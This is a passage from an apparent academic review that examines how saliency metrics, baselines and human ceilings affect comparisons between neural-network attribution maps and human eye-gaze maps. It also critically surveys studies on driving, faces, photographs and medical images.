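Here $\sigma_{PQ}$ is the covariance of the two maps in the window, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. In the table, the four cells form one window and the constants are omitted.

| Measure | Diffuse, right cell | Sharp, wrong cell | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
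| Pearson | 1.00 | −0.33 | no value |
| Spearman | 1.00 | −0.33 | no value |
| NSS | 1.04 | −0.35 | no value |
| AUC | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| SIM | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Cosine | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| MAE (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| SSIM | 0.60 | −0.33 | 0.00 |

SIM, cosine similarity, Jensen-Shannon similarity and MAE all rank the blank map above the sharp wrong one. That order is defensible, since a blank map does not point to a wrong place. The size of the scores is more misleading, because values of 0.55, 0.69 and 0.85 look like considerable agreement even though the blank map contains no information about the image.

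### How the choice of measure favours certain maps

The gaze map would score better than the diffuse map on SIM, cosine, Jensen-Shannon, MAE and SSIM, but no better on Pearson, Spearman, NSS and AUC. In *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017) showed that no single map can do best on every common measure, even if its maker knows exactly how likely people are to look at each place. They invented a distribution of fixations, derived the best map for each measure and tested the maps on 1,000 simulated sets of 100 fixations. Each map did best on the measure it was designed for. The true distribution scores best on NSS, and a blurred version of it scores best on Pearson. Any map that ranks places correctly by how likely people are to look at them gets the best score on AUC.

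Their solution converts a model's predicted probabilities into a separate map for each measure. This cannot be done with attribution maps, which divide or trace a class score and contain no fixation probabilities to convert. The result of comparing two attribution methods can therefore depend partly on which one happens to produce maps of the shape the measure favours.

Bylinskii and colleagues tested how strongly different metrics penalise missing values by setting randomly chosen bright pixels of fixation maps to zero and comparing the damaged maps with the originals. When half of these pixels were removed, SIM fell by 61% of the distance between its upper limit and chance, compared with 36% for AUC and 30% for Pearson correlation. A speckled relevance map with many zeros inside the object will therefore score lower on SIM than a smooth Grad-CAM map of the same region. AUC hardly penalises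 low, nonzero values in places where nobody looked.

A large dark background shared by two maps raises their average SSIM, because in a window where both maps are black, only the constants remain in the formula and the result is 1. Noise lowers the average. Binder and colleagues proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the expected magnitude of SSIM is smallest when two maps are uncorrelated within each window, which is why noisy maps can do so well in the randomisation test.

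### Overlap, mass and co-variation

Because each measure misses something, Stefani and colleagues report three together. They use Jensen-Shannon similarity for support overlap, which is the extent to which two maps place their weight in the same region. For mass discrepancy, the difference in the amount of weight at each place, they use a chi-square similarity:

$$\mathrm{CSS}=1-\sum_i\frac{(P_i-Q_i)^2}{P_i+Q_i}$$

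The score runs from −1, for maps with no region in common, to 1, for identical maps. Because of the division, a given difference lowers the score more where both maps are faint. Pearson correlation measures whether the maps rise and fall together, regardless of their contrast.

Using several metrics together can reveal differences that a single score would miss. For one network's maps of chest X-rays, Jensen-Shannon similarity was 0.82 and chi-square similarity 0.87, but Pearson correlation was −0.01. Stefani and colleagues conclude that these maps locate the right regions but give no information about how strongly to attend to them.

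The same scores can also be read less favourably. If gaze were (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) and the network's map (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2), Jensen-Shannon similarity would be 0.99, chi-square similarity 0.96 and Pearson correlation 0. Both maps spread over the whole image, so they overlap everywhere, and the network has located nothing. Stefani and colleagues subtract each map's lowest value before comparing, which would remove the even background in this small example. But in a map with thousands of pixels, a single black pixel makes the lowest value zero, and the subtraction then leaves the background unchanged. Scoring a blank map on the same X-rays would help to decide between the two readings.

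### Choices made before measuring

Some relevance maps contain negative values, whereas gaze maps never do. Suppose the relevance of the four cells is (2, −3, 1, 0), and gaze is again (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The Pearson correlation is 0.62 with the signs kept, 0.87 with the negative value set to zero, and 0.26 with absolute values. Setting negatives to zero, as Stefani and colleagues do, tests whether people look at evidence for the class. Taking absolute values tests whether they look at anything that influenced the score, including evidence against the class.

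The signs also matter when researchers compare two attribution maps. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient-times-input maps from before and after they randomised a network's weights. The Spearman correlation fell to about zero almost immediately when they kept the signs, but stayed high when they took absolute values. These maps multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so they keep some of the image's pattern of light and dark even if the gradient is random. Maps made with LRP's epsilon rule resemble gradient times input, so a pattern they share with gaze may come from the photograph rather than from anything the network learned.

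Two correlation measures can also give different results when both use absolute values. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), randomising the final layer reduced the rank correlation between the maps more sharply than the Pearson correlation.

Researchers also choose how much to blur the gaze map. For the MIT300 images, Bylinskii and colleagues used the customary one degree of visual angle. Van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, blurred their gaze maps by 15 pixels on images 224 pixels wide. In the four-cell example, heavier blurring might turn the gaze map into (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The diffuse map's SIM would then rise from 0.7 to 1, although neither the network nor the viewers had changed. Bylinskii and colleagues found SIM the most sensitive to such mismatches. Even a map centred on the right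 spot reaches the maximum score only if its blur matches that of the gaze map. Researchers can often raise the agreement of a speckled relevance map by smoothing it.

Rescaling the maps can reverse their ranking. When both maps sum to 1, the blank map has a lower MAE than the sharp wrong one, 0.23 against 0.30. Dividing every map by its highest value instead makes the blank map 1 everywhere and raises its MAE to 0.64, while that of the sharp map is 0.43. Subtracting each map's lowest value before rescaling turns both the gaze map and the diffuse map into (1, 0, 0, 0), which raises the diffuse map's SIM from 0.7 to 1 and lowers that of the sharp wrong map from 0.4 to 0.

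A published formula does not always make clear how the researchers computed a metric. *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI* (Zhukov, Benois-Pineau and Giot, 2022) defines SIM as a sum of minima but describes gaze maps scaled to a maximum of 1. Unless a later step makes both maps sum to 1, SIM computed this way can exceed 1 and is not comparable with other published values. Every kind of rescaling also discards the total of a relevance map, which LRP's conservation rule preserves, so two maps that divide scores of 5 and 50 in the same proportions become identical.

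People can look at any point in an image, but the peak of a Grad-CAM map can lie only on the grid of the layer that produced it. In the two networks that van Dyck and colleagues studied, the late layers had grids of 7 by 7 and 4 by 4 cells, so each cell covered 32 by 32 or 56 by 56 pixels, respectively. They suspected that such mismatches kept the MAE above some minimum even when the regions matched perfectly. For part of their analysis, they divided each image into 16 blocks and checked whether the network's peak and people's fixations fell in the same block, which would happen by chance in 6.25% of cases.

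A coarser grid makes the comparison fairer but also more lenient. If the first two of the four cells are neighbours, merging the cells in pairs turns both the gaze map and the sharp wrong map into (0.8, 0.2), so they agree perfectly. On the original grid, moving the sharp map's peak to the farthest cell would not change its score on any of the nine measures. A further measure, earth mover's distance, distinguishes near misses from distant ones because it calculates how far the weight in one map would have to move to match the other.

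Enlarging a coarse map also inflates the apparent amount of data. Stefani and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps of 14 by 14 cells with gaze on images of 448 by 448 pixels. Interpolation turns those 196 values into 200,704, but neighbouring pixels are nearly identical. A significance test that counts each pixel as a separate observation will greatly exaggerate the certainty of the result, so researchers should count each image as one observation.

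### Baselines for an uninformative map

The centre bias of photographs and of gaze lets two maps agree without having anything else in common. Bylinskii and colleagues measured its effect with several simple maps on the MIT benchmark's 300 images:

| Map compared with people's gaze | SIM | Pearson | NSS | AUC | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited number of other viewers (estimate) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.29 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
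| One other viewer | 0.38 | 0.53 | 1.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Centred blob | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Gaze map of another image | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Blank map | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A blob at the center of every image predicts gaze almost as well as another person's fixations do when measured by AUC, and better when measured by SIM. One person makes few fixations, so most of their map is zero, which lowers its SIM score. An attribution map with an AUC of 0.75 is far above chance but still predicts gaze less well than the blob.

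The gaze map of another image is a useful second baseline because it has the same blur and patchiness as real gaze. It also captures habits of looking that a smooth blob misses. In van Dyck and colleagues' experiment, for example, images appeared to the left or right of the starting point, and early fixations tended to land on the side of the image nearer that point.

Shuffled AUC builds this comparison into the measure. It tests whether a map gives higher values to places people fixated in this image than to places they fixated in other images. Both sets of places cluster in the middle, so the blob's score falls to 0.51. But if the only interesting object is in the centre, a map that correctly marks it may also score close to chance.

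Neither baseline accounts for the edges in the photograph. People look at objects, which have more edges than empty sky, so a simple edge map can partly agree with gaze. An attribution map should therefore agree with gaze better than an edge map does before anyone credits the agreement to the classifier.

The untrained-network baseline is the most demanding of these controls. The researcher gives the same network random weights, applies the same attribution method, prepares the maps in the same way and measures their agreement with gaze. These maps can show the edges in an image even though the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that slides one random 3-by-3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the nearby ReLUs that are active, out of a possible nine. In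 an even area, all nine are active or all are inactive, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge, only some are active, so the value changes and the edge appears in the map.

Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the same applies to deeper networks, so it is better to measure the baseline for each network than to assume it is zero. Only the agreement above this baseline can come from training. Because one set of random weights may be unusual, the researcher should average the baseline over several sets.

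### The human ceiling

People do not look at exactly the same places, so no map can be expected to match one group's gaze map perfectly. To estimate the highest achievable score, Bylinskii and colleagues used the fixations of one group of viewers to predict those of another group of equal size. They increased the group size from 1 to 19, about half of the 39 viewers, then fitted a curve to the scores and extrapolated it to infinitely many viewers. AUC levelled off at 0.92, below its maximum of 1, because even a perfect gaze map cannot predict every fixation.

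A researcher can also set the ceiling at the score one viewer gets against all the others, which lowers it from 1 to 0.53 for Pearson correlation. The higher ceiling suits a map meant to represent people in general, while the lower one helps show whether a network differs from the group more than a typical person does. Neither ceiling can be calculated for some datasets, such as the chest X-rays used by Stefani and colleagues, because a single radiologist supplied all the gaze recordings.

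With a baseline $b$ and a ceiling $c$, a score $s$ becomes a share of the possible agreement:

$$\frac{s-b}{c-b}$$

Suppose a network's maps had an average Pearson correlation of 0.45 with gaze on the MIT images. On a scale from the blank map (0) to the single viewer (0.53), the network would score 0.45 / 0.53, or 85%. On a scale from the centred blob (0.38) to the unlimited group (1), it would score 0.07 / 0.62, or 11%.

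## Experiments comparing network maps with human gaze

Researchers have rarely compared relevance maps of convolutional networks with recorded gaze. They have made this comparison more often for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. Most of these studies found some agreement, but they used different baselines, and hardly any included an untrained network.

### Relevance maps and drivers' gaze

In *Matching Representations of Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Eye Gaze for Human-Machine Interaction*, Hwu, Levy and colleagues (2021) made what they believed was the first comparison of LRP maps with drivers' gaze. They used DR(eye)VE, a set of recordings of people driving real cars while wearing eye-tracking glasses. It contains more than 500,000 dashcam frames, each with a map of where the driver looked just before and after it. Annotators marked when drivers were attending to the road.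 Hwu and colleagues removed night drives and the many frames in which nothing notable happened and the driver looked at the centre of the view, which left 56,266 frames to analyse.

Their network was VGG-16 with a new output layer that predicts the car's steering and speed. DR(eye)VE does not include these values, so they estimated them from how the view changed between consecutive frames. They made LRP maps for three versions of the network. The first had random weights throughout. The second had ImageNet weights and a random output layer. The third kept the ImageNet weights, and only its output layer was trained on driving frames.

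For comparison, they used the gaze predictor DeepGaze II and a simple method called spectral residual, which finds unusual regions from the image's spatial frequencies and involves no training. The table gives the median scores against the drivers' gaze maps:

| Map | Cosine, all frames | Cosine, attentive | Cosine, inattentive | "Spearman correlation" as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral residual | 0.00624 | 0.00619 | 0.00649 | 1,222.1 |
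| LRP, random weights | 0.00914 | 0.00906 | 0.00958 | 1,022.7 |
| LRP, ImageNet weights | 0.01114 | 0.01109 | 0.01144 | 801.6 |
| LRP, after driving training | 0.01330 | 0.01337 | 0.01297 | 857.0 |
| DeepGaze II | 0.01332 | 0.01319 | 0.01422 | 1,577.7 |

The driving network's relevance maps matched human gaze as well as DeepGaze II did, measured by cosine similarity, although they were made without gaze data. But the untrained network reached 69% of the driving network's score, so only the remaining 31% can come from training, and about half of that came from the ImageNet weights.

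The other half of the gain came from training the output layer, and it may have little to do with driving. Before that, the layer had random weights, so LRP was dividing up a meaningless mixture of features. Hwu and colleagues suspected that the untrained layers caused the background noise in the ImageNet maps. The new output layer has only 1,026 weights, and training it on another task, such as recognising the weather, might have removed the noise just as well. Comparing maps from the two tasks would show how much of the gain depends on driving.

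The published Spearman values fall outside the range −1 to 1, so they cannot be correlation coefficients. The paper gives the usual formula but does not explain the scale. If higher values still mean more agreement, as Hwu and colleagues assume, the untrained network agreed with gaze better than either trained version, and spectral residual did better than all three. They suggest that rank correlation suits LRP maps badly because these maps consist of diffuse outlines, while gaze is concentrated in one spot. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that only cosine similarity supports their main result.

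The cosine values are also surprisingly small. If a driver's gaze covered 1% of the frame evenly, a uniform map would have a cosine of 0.1 with it, more than seven times the best score in the table. The study does not compare the methods with a uniform map or a centred blob, so readers cannot tell whether any method beats an uninformative map.

The difference between attentive and inattentive driving is more informative. After the network was trained to drive, its relevance maps agreed with gaze about 3% better when drivers were attentive. DeepGaze II agreed about 7% less well in attentive frames, and the other maps slightly less well. This fits the researchers' prediction that attentive drivers look at what matters for driving, while inattentive drivers look at whatever stands out. They report that the differences are statistically significant, but many of the 56,266 frames come from the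 same drives, and frames recorded close together are too similar to be independent observations.

Using an object detector, Hwu and colleagues also found that traffic lights and vehicles gained relevance after the network was trained on driving. In one frame, a driver waiting at a junction was looking at a traffic light that was almost invisible in the ImageNet map but clear in the driving map. Stop signs did not gain relevance in the same way, partly because the detector often mistook other signs for them. In a motorway scene, subtracting the ImageNet map from the driving map left mostly lane markings and road edges. The researchers concluded that relevance maps alone may predict gaze poorly but could help direct an inattentive driver to something important.

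### Relevance maps and gaze on faces

Schiller and colleagues (2020) had earlier compared LRP maps with human gaze in facial expression recognition. According to Hwu and colleagues, who adopted the study's two measures, it found some correlation between the parts of the face people looked at and the parts relevant to the network.

Faces are a difficult test case. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, point out that pictures of faces have nearly the same layout, with only small details separating the categories. If the eyes and mouth are always in about the same place, one person's gaze map for one face will partly match a relevance map for any other face. The most useful baseline is therefore the gaze map for a different face, which shows how much of the agreement comes from the common layout.

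### Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and attention modules

*Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) makes the broadest comparison, covering many networks and attribution methods but only 25 images. It uses six kinds of human map for each image. In one task, people rated how recognisable small patches of the image were. In another, they judged whether a red dot had moved slightly, which measures how precisely people see at each location. In a third, each person saw a dot and marked its position from memory, and the next person saw the dot at that marked position. After 20 rounds, the dots had drifted towards landmarks in the scene. The other three maps came from existing eye-tracking data, recorded while about 20 people per task looked freely, searched for a named object or searched for salient places.

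The paper reports 79 new experiments and 7,810 participants. The participant total counts completed online assignments, and one person could complete several, so the number of different people is lower. The total also includes 3,600 participants in a later recognition test. The number of images limits the conclusions more than the number of people does, because 25 photographs cannot represent the variety of scenes that people and networks encounter.

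Langlois and colleagues combined the six maps of each image into one by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of their variation as possible. The combined map captured 53% of the variation. They compared this map with the maps of AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and two newer networks, one of them a transformer. For networks without an attention module, they made the maps with three versions of guided backpropagation and three methods based on class activation maps, including Grad-CAM. They also tested two kinds of attention module.

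Before measuring the Pearson correlation, the researchers blurred each method's maps by the amount that gave the highest agreement with the human maps. This removes the disadvantage of speckled maps, but choosing the blur on the test images could inflate the scores. To check for this, they chose the blur on 12 images and tested it on the other 13, and the results hardly changed.

On average, guided backpropagation maps had a correlation of 0.51 with the combined human map, attention modules 0.38, and class activation methods 0.27. The best single result was 0.71, from AlexNet with a version of guided backpropagation that averages over several noisy copies of the image. The supplement, *Appendix to "Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity"*, also pairs three of the four networks that have an attention module with similar networks without one:

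| Network and training images | Weights of the attention module | Guided backpropagation, network without the module |
|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-100 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.63 |

Although the attention weights are part of the network's computation, they resembled the human maps less than the attribution maps did. The table partly compares map formats, however, because the module in both ResNets builds its weights from class activation maps, and maps of that type also had the lowest scores in the networks without a module. The lower scores therefore do not show that the modules select less human-like regions.

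The choice of attribution method explained 35.9% of the variance in agreement between the maps and human gaze, and the network's architecture explained 25.3%. The training images, which were full-sized photographs of objects, pictures of 32 by 32 pixels or scenes, explained only 1.5%. Guided backpropagation is known to keep tracing the outlines of objects even after researchers randomise many of a network's upper layers. The high agreement may therefore come largely from edges in the photographs, which attract people's gaze and dominate these maps. Langlois and colleagues used only trained networks, so their data cannot show whether the agreement comes from these edges or from what the networks learned.

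The researchers compared the network maps with two hand-built saliency models, GBVS and a method that looks for regions enclosed by a boundary. The best network maps predicted the human maps about as well as these models did. The researchers considered this a success because the network maps had not been designed to predict human attention. But neither hand-built model recognises objects, which suggests that a map can agree this well with human maps without any information about what a classifier has learned.

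*Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) argues that researchers should compare a network's attention weights with goal-driven human attention, because human attention inspired the design of attention modules. Gaze recorded while people perform the same task as the network is a fairer standard than gaze recorded during free viewing. However, the shared inspiration is no reason to expect a match, because training adjusts the weights only to reduce the network's errors. The paper itself cites evidence that human and network attention do not match in networks that answer questions about pictures.

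### Masking images with maps

Langlois and colleagues went beyond correlation by using the maps to hide parts of images. In the first experiment, they showed each picture in black and white for a fifth of a second, with about half of it visible through a network's map. Participants then chose the list of words that best described the picture. In the control condition, a map of another image, rotated by a random angle, determined which part was visible. The researchers kept only control maps whose correlation with the picture's own map was below 0.4.

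People recognised the pictures better through the correct maps with all three attribution methods. The advantage was largest for guided backpropagation, which had also agreed best with the human maps, and smaller for Grad-CAM and a related method. These maps therefore mark regions people can use to recognise a picture. The test does not establish that the network used those regions, because an edge detector that outlined the main object would probably pass it too. Revealing the middle of the picture, or its most detailed areas, would have been a stricter control than using a rotated map of another picture.

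In the second experiment, the researchers masked colour images with human maps, gave them to the networks and recorded how far each network's original top class fell in its ranking. For all six kinds of human map, the class fell less when an image was masked with its own map than with the maps of the other 24 images. This difference was smaller for fixation maps than for the ratings of recognisable patches. Networks can evidently use the regions that people find important, but the experiment does not show that they rely mainly on these regions when given the whole image.

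### First fixations and the Grad-CAM grid

Van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues designed their experiment to make the human task as similar as possible to a network's. A network like theirs processes an image in a single pass, without feedback from later to earlier layers. They took the first 150 milliseconds of gaze inside the image as the nearest human equivalent, because feedback in the brain is thought to begin after about that time. They tested 45 people on 420 images from 12 categories, such as dog, snake, house and ball. Each image appeared to the left or right of where the person was looking, so the person had to move their eyes to see it properly.

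In half of the trials, the picture vanished after 150 milliseconds and the person had to name its category. In the others, it stayed for three seconds and the person rated how arousing and pleasant it was. People could not tell the two kinds of trial apart in the first 150 milliseconds, so the researchers could treat early gaze as the same in both.

They compared this gaze with Grad-CAM maps from the standard network ResNet18 and from vNet, whose filters cover larger areas in each successive layer, as receptive fields do along the brain's visual pathway. They trained both networks on about 15,000 images. They also took a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer for the 12 categories.

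When the researchers plotted the brightest point of every map, they saw the coarse grids of the late layers, 7 by 7 for ResNet18 and 4 by 4 for vNet. They therefore divided each image into 16 blocks and compared Grad-CAM peaks with fixations by block. They believed that no earlier comparison of people and networks had accounted for the grid, and warned that it limits the conclusions of earlier work, including their own comparison of whole heat maps.

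The map's peak and people's average fixation fell in the same block in 17.14% of images for vNet and 11.67% for ResNet18. The chance level of 6.25% assumes that all blocks are equally likely, but nearly all the average fixations lay in the four central blocks. Always choosing the most common of these four would therefore match people's gaze in at least about 25% of images, which is better than either network did.

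The difference in grid size may also have favoured vNet. The cells of vNet's 4 by 4 grid coincide with the 16 blocks, so 4 of its 16 possible peaks, or 25%, are in the central blocks. In ResNet18's 7 by 7 grid, 9 of 49 are, or 18%. If both networks' peaks had been placed at random, vNet would have matched central fixations about 1.4 times as often as ResNet18. The actual ratio was 1.5. Van Dyck and colleagues attribute vNet's lead to its more brain-like filters, but the difference in grids could account for most of it.

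The most accurate network, a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, agreed least with people's early fixations and had the highest mean absolute error against their later gaze, at 0.32. It classified 95.48% of the images correctly, compared with 89.96% for people. The newly trained ResNet18 had an error of 0.29 and an accuracy of 70.48%, while the newly trained vNet had an error of 0.22 and an accuracy of 76.43%. The maps' error was no higher on 60 images that people classified correctly and both newly trained networks got wrong than on 145 images that people and the networks all classified correctly.

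Peaks in the networks' maps coincided with gaze more often on pictures of living things, especially people and dogs, perhaps because both the networks and the viewers responded to faces. Peaks from early layers matched gaze more often than those from middle or late layers. Early layers respond to edges and colours and have the least to do with the final category, so part of the agreement did not require recognising the object.

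### How the viewers' task changes the result

Müller and colleagues noted that researchers had mostly varied the network or the attribution method and paid less attention to how they collected the human data. Müller's team therefore asked 25 people to classify 60 photographs three times. In the first round, people pressed a key for the category while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. In the second, they also had to look deliberately at the areas that mattered most for their decision. In the third, they outlined the relevant area with the mouse.

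A third of the pictures contained one distinctive object, a lighthouse or a windmill. Another third showed offices or dining rooms, which people recognise from several pieces of furniture together. The rest were deserts and wheat fields, with no object that defines the category. The researchers compared the human maps with Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet-152 trained on photographs of places. They kept the 5% of each map with the highest values and calculated the share of this area that two maps had in common, known as the Dice score:

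| Maps compared | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and ordinary gaze | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Grad-CAM and deliberate gaze | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Grad-CAM and drawn areas | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary and deliberate gaze | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

Two areas placed at random would overlap by 0.05 on average, so the score of 0.06 for landscapes is practically chance. If 0.05 is the baseline and the agreement between the two gaze tasks is the ceiling, Grad-CAM reached 57% of the possible agreement with ordinary gaze for objects, 31% for indoor scenes and 21% for landscapes. These percentages are rough because people's tendency to look at the middle would raise the baseline, and the ceiling compares the same people with themselves, so it is probably higher than the agreement between two separate groups.

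Pearson correlation on the complete maps gave a different result. Grad-CAM's correlation with ordinary gaze was 0.31 for objects, 0.24 for indoor scenes and 0.30 for landscapes, with no significant effect of image type. Its correlation with the drawn areas was higher, at 0.52 to 0.55 for all three. This may be partly because the drawn areas were larger. Across all participants, they covered 74% of the average indoor scene, while ordinary gaze covered 18%. A broad map drawn by many people resembles a broad Grad-CAM map in overall shape, even if their brightest parts lie in different places.

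Individual pictures showed why the Grad-CAM and human gaze maps differed. For lighthouses and windmills, Grad-CAM tended to highlight the lower part of the building, whereas people looked at the top, which is more distinctive. In one urban scene it highlighted a car instead of the lighthouse, and it missed a lighthouse standing in snow. In offices, people always looked at any person in the picture, while the Grad-CAM maps highlighted a face only once. People also looked at the centre of landscapes when nothing was there, a pattern absent from the Grad-CAM maps. Some of the disagreement therefore came from human viewing habits that have little to do with classification.

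Asking people to look deliberately made surprisingly little difference. The two gaze maps were similar for all image types, and deliberate gaze overlapped noticeably more with Grad-CAM only in indoor scenes. But everyone did the three tasks in the same order with the same pictures, so by the second and third rounds they were classifying images they had already seen. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by giving different tasks to different people. Two groups viewed 200 photographs, each containing at least one person. A group of 27 had to say what somebody in the picture was paying attention to, and a group of 22 described the whole scene.

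### Medical images

Radiologists often read chest X-rays for a different purpose than the classifier's, which limits the use of their gaze as a standard, even though it seems a better one than the gaze of casual viewers, who lack an expert's definite purpose. Lanfredi and colleagues (2021) and Karargyris and colleagues (2021) tracked radiologists' eyes while they dictated their findings, and Müller and colleagues note that a comprehensive report leads the reader to look over much of the image. A classifier that only has to detect one disease may need a single region, in which case a faithful map of the classifier would not highlight some of the places where good radiologists look.

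According to the same review, Lanfredi and colleagues found more agreement between network maps and radiologists' gaze on abnormal X-rays than on normal ones. A visible abnormality, like a lighthouse in a photograph, gives both the radiologist and the network something specific to respond to. On a normal X-ray, the radiologist has to check everything and, as in a photograph of a desert, no particular region explains the answer.

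Singh and colleagues (2020) studied skin diseases using outlines drawn by people instead of gaze. Müller and colleagues report that agreement was low for images that included certain body parts, because the network's maps highlighted lips, hair or fingernails instead of the diseased skin. Such maps may still be entirely faithful, since some skin diseases are more common on particular parts of the body. Muddamsetty and colleagues (2021) used gaze on medical images, and their results varied with the attribution method, as did those of Langlois and colleagues on ordinary photographs.

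### Comparing different kinds of network

Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) compared convolutional networks, vision transformers and Vision Mamba models, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They trained the networks to classify bird photographs, chest X-rays and faces showing emotions. The networks received no gaze data in training, so any agreement with gaze would have to come from learning to classify or from the attribution method.

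The researchers report that convolutional networks had diffuse maps that correlated well with gaze in general settings, while the transformers' maps highlighted small, distinctive details. The Mamba models did well on medical images, but on natural images their relevance was distributed differently from human gaze. These differences may come from the mapping methods as well as the networks, because the researchers used Grad-CAM and two related methods for the convolutional networks, an adapted version of LRP for the transformers, and another version of LRP for the Mamba models.

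Each kind of network therefore had its own attribution methods, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the network from the effect of the method. Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, so its map would be diffuse even if a convolutional network had used only a few small details. This is a serious concern because Langlois and colleagues found that the method explained more of the variance than the architecture did. A fairer design would use at least one method on all three kinds of network. Covering patches of the image and measuring the change in the class score would work, because it needs no access to a network's internal structure.

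This study uses LRP extensively, but none of its LRP maps describes a convolutional network, so it does not add to the evidence from drivers and facial expressions about whether relevance maps of such networks resemble gaze. Some other recent work uses systems for which outsiders cannot compute relevance maps. For example, *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) compares average gaze on 33 images with heat maps of risk from GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI has not released.

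### Patterns across the studies

The studies differ most in what they offer as a comparison for the agreement they measured:

| Study | Images | Network maps | Comparisons for the agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwu and colleagues | 56,266 dashcam frames | LRP | Untrained network, gaze predictor, spectral residual |
| Langlois and colleagues | 25 photographs | Guided backpropagation, class activation methods, attention modules | Two hand-built saliency models |
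| Van Dyck and colleagues | 420 photographs | Grad-CAM | Chance, with all blocks equally likely |
| Müller and colleagues | 60 photographs | Grad-CAM | Agreement between three human tasks |

None of the four studies compared its network maps with a centred blob, although people's tendency to look at the middle affected the gaze data in at least three of them. Only the driving study included an untrained network, whose cosine score was 69% of the trained network's. This shows that the baseline can be far from zero, but the figure comes from one architecture, one set of random weights and doubtful measurements, so it cannot be applied to the other studies.

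The scores vary widely, but less so when the attribution methods are similar. Langlois and colleagues found an average Pearson correlation of 0.27 between the combined human map and maps from Grad-CAM and related methods. Müller and colleagues, using a different network, images and participants, found 0.28 between Grad-CAM and ordinary gaze. These two results may be close partly by chance, since only one study blurred its maps for the best fit. The much higher values of 0.5 to 0.7 came from guided backpropagation, after the researchers had adjusted the blur.

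Network maps tend to agree more with gaze when an image contains one obvious thing to look at. Agreement was higher for lighthouses and windmills than for landscapes, for living things than for objects, and for abnormal X-rays than for normal ones. The exception is Müller and colleagues' own Pearson correlation, which did not depend on the type of image. In pictures with one prominent object, almost any map that responds to objects will coincide with gaze, even a predicted saliency map unconnected to the classifier.

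The evidence is mixed on whether better networks agree more with human gaze. Van Dyck and colleagues' most accurate network agreed least with gaze. Langlois and colleagues found the best match with AlexNet, the oldest network they tested, but their ResNets had the highest average agreement, at 0.54. Müller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which deeper networks agreed better with people. In most of these comparisons, the architecture, the training images or the size of the feature maps changed along with accuracy and depth, so they do not isolate the effect of learning to classify more accurately.

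## What agreement and disagreement with human gaze show

Researchers have concluded from matches between a network's attribution map and people's gaze that the map is faithful and that the network sees as people do. Both conclusions depend on assumptions that a similarity score cannot test.

### Two inferences from the same match

The argument that a matching map is faithful has three premises:

1. The gaze map marks the parts of the image that people used to recognise it.
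2. The network used the same parts.
3. An attribution map that misreported what the network used would not match the gaze map.

Zhukov and colleagues nearly state this argument in full. They reason that deep networks are inspired by biology and should imitate human decisions, so when a network classifies an image correctly, a good attribution method should highlight the area that attracted people's attention.

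The argument that the network sees as people do shares the premise about gaze but needs two others:

1. The gaze map marks the parts of the image that people used to recognise it.
2. The attribution map correctly marks the parts that the network used.
3. A network that uses the same parts of an image as people do also processes them in the same way.

A single agreement score cannot show both that the map is faithful and that the network uses what people use, because a researcher has to assume either one to show the other.

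*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025), a study of vision-language models, comes close to this circular reasoning. Earlier researchers had found a rank correlation of −0.20 between such a model's maps and maps of human attention, and concluded that these models attend to very different places from people. Shen's attribution method, applied to a different model, gave +0.25. Shen took this as a sign that the negative correlation came from the earlier method rather than from the models. If a method is trusted because its maps agree with human attention, those maps cannot count as independent evidence that the model resembles people. Shen also tested the maps by removing parts of the images, and the argument depends on that test.

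### What gaze leaves out

People can recognise things they are not looking at. In the invented photograph of the woman on the horse, someone who looks only at the rider's face can still identify the horse with their peripheral vision. The gaze map would then leave out the part of the image they used to identify it. People also look at things they do not need, such as the empty middle of a landscape in Müller and colleagues' experiment.

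Another difficulty is that Zhukov and colleagues took their gaze data from SALICON's mouse movements, which participants made without a task. They defend this by arguing that conspicuous things attract attention only in the first moments, after which viewers interpret the scene and turn to meaningful objects. That may be true, but a meaningful object isn't necessarily the one the network has to name. If the network has to name the horse in a picture of a horse and rider, a viewer without a task has as much reason to study the rider as the horse.

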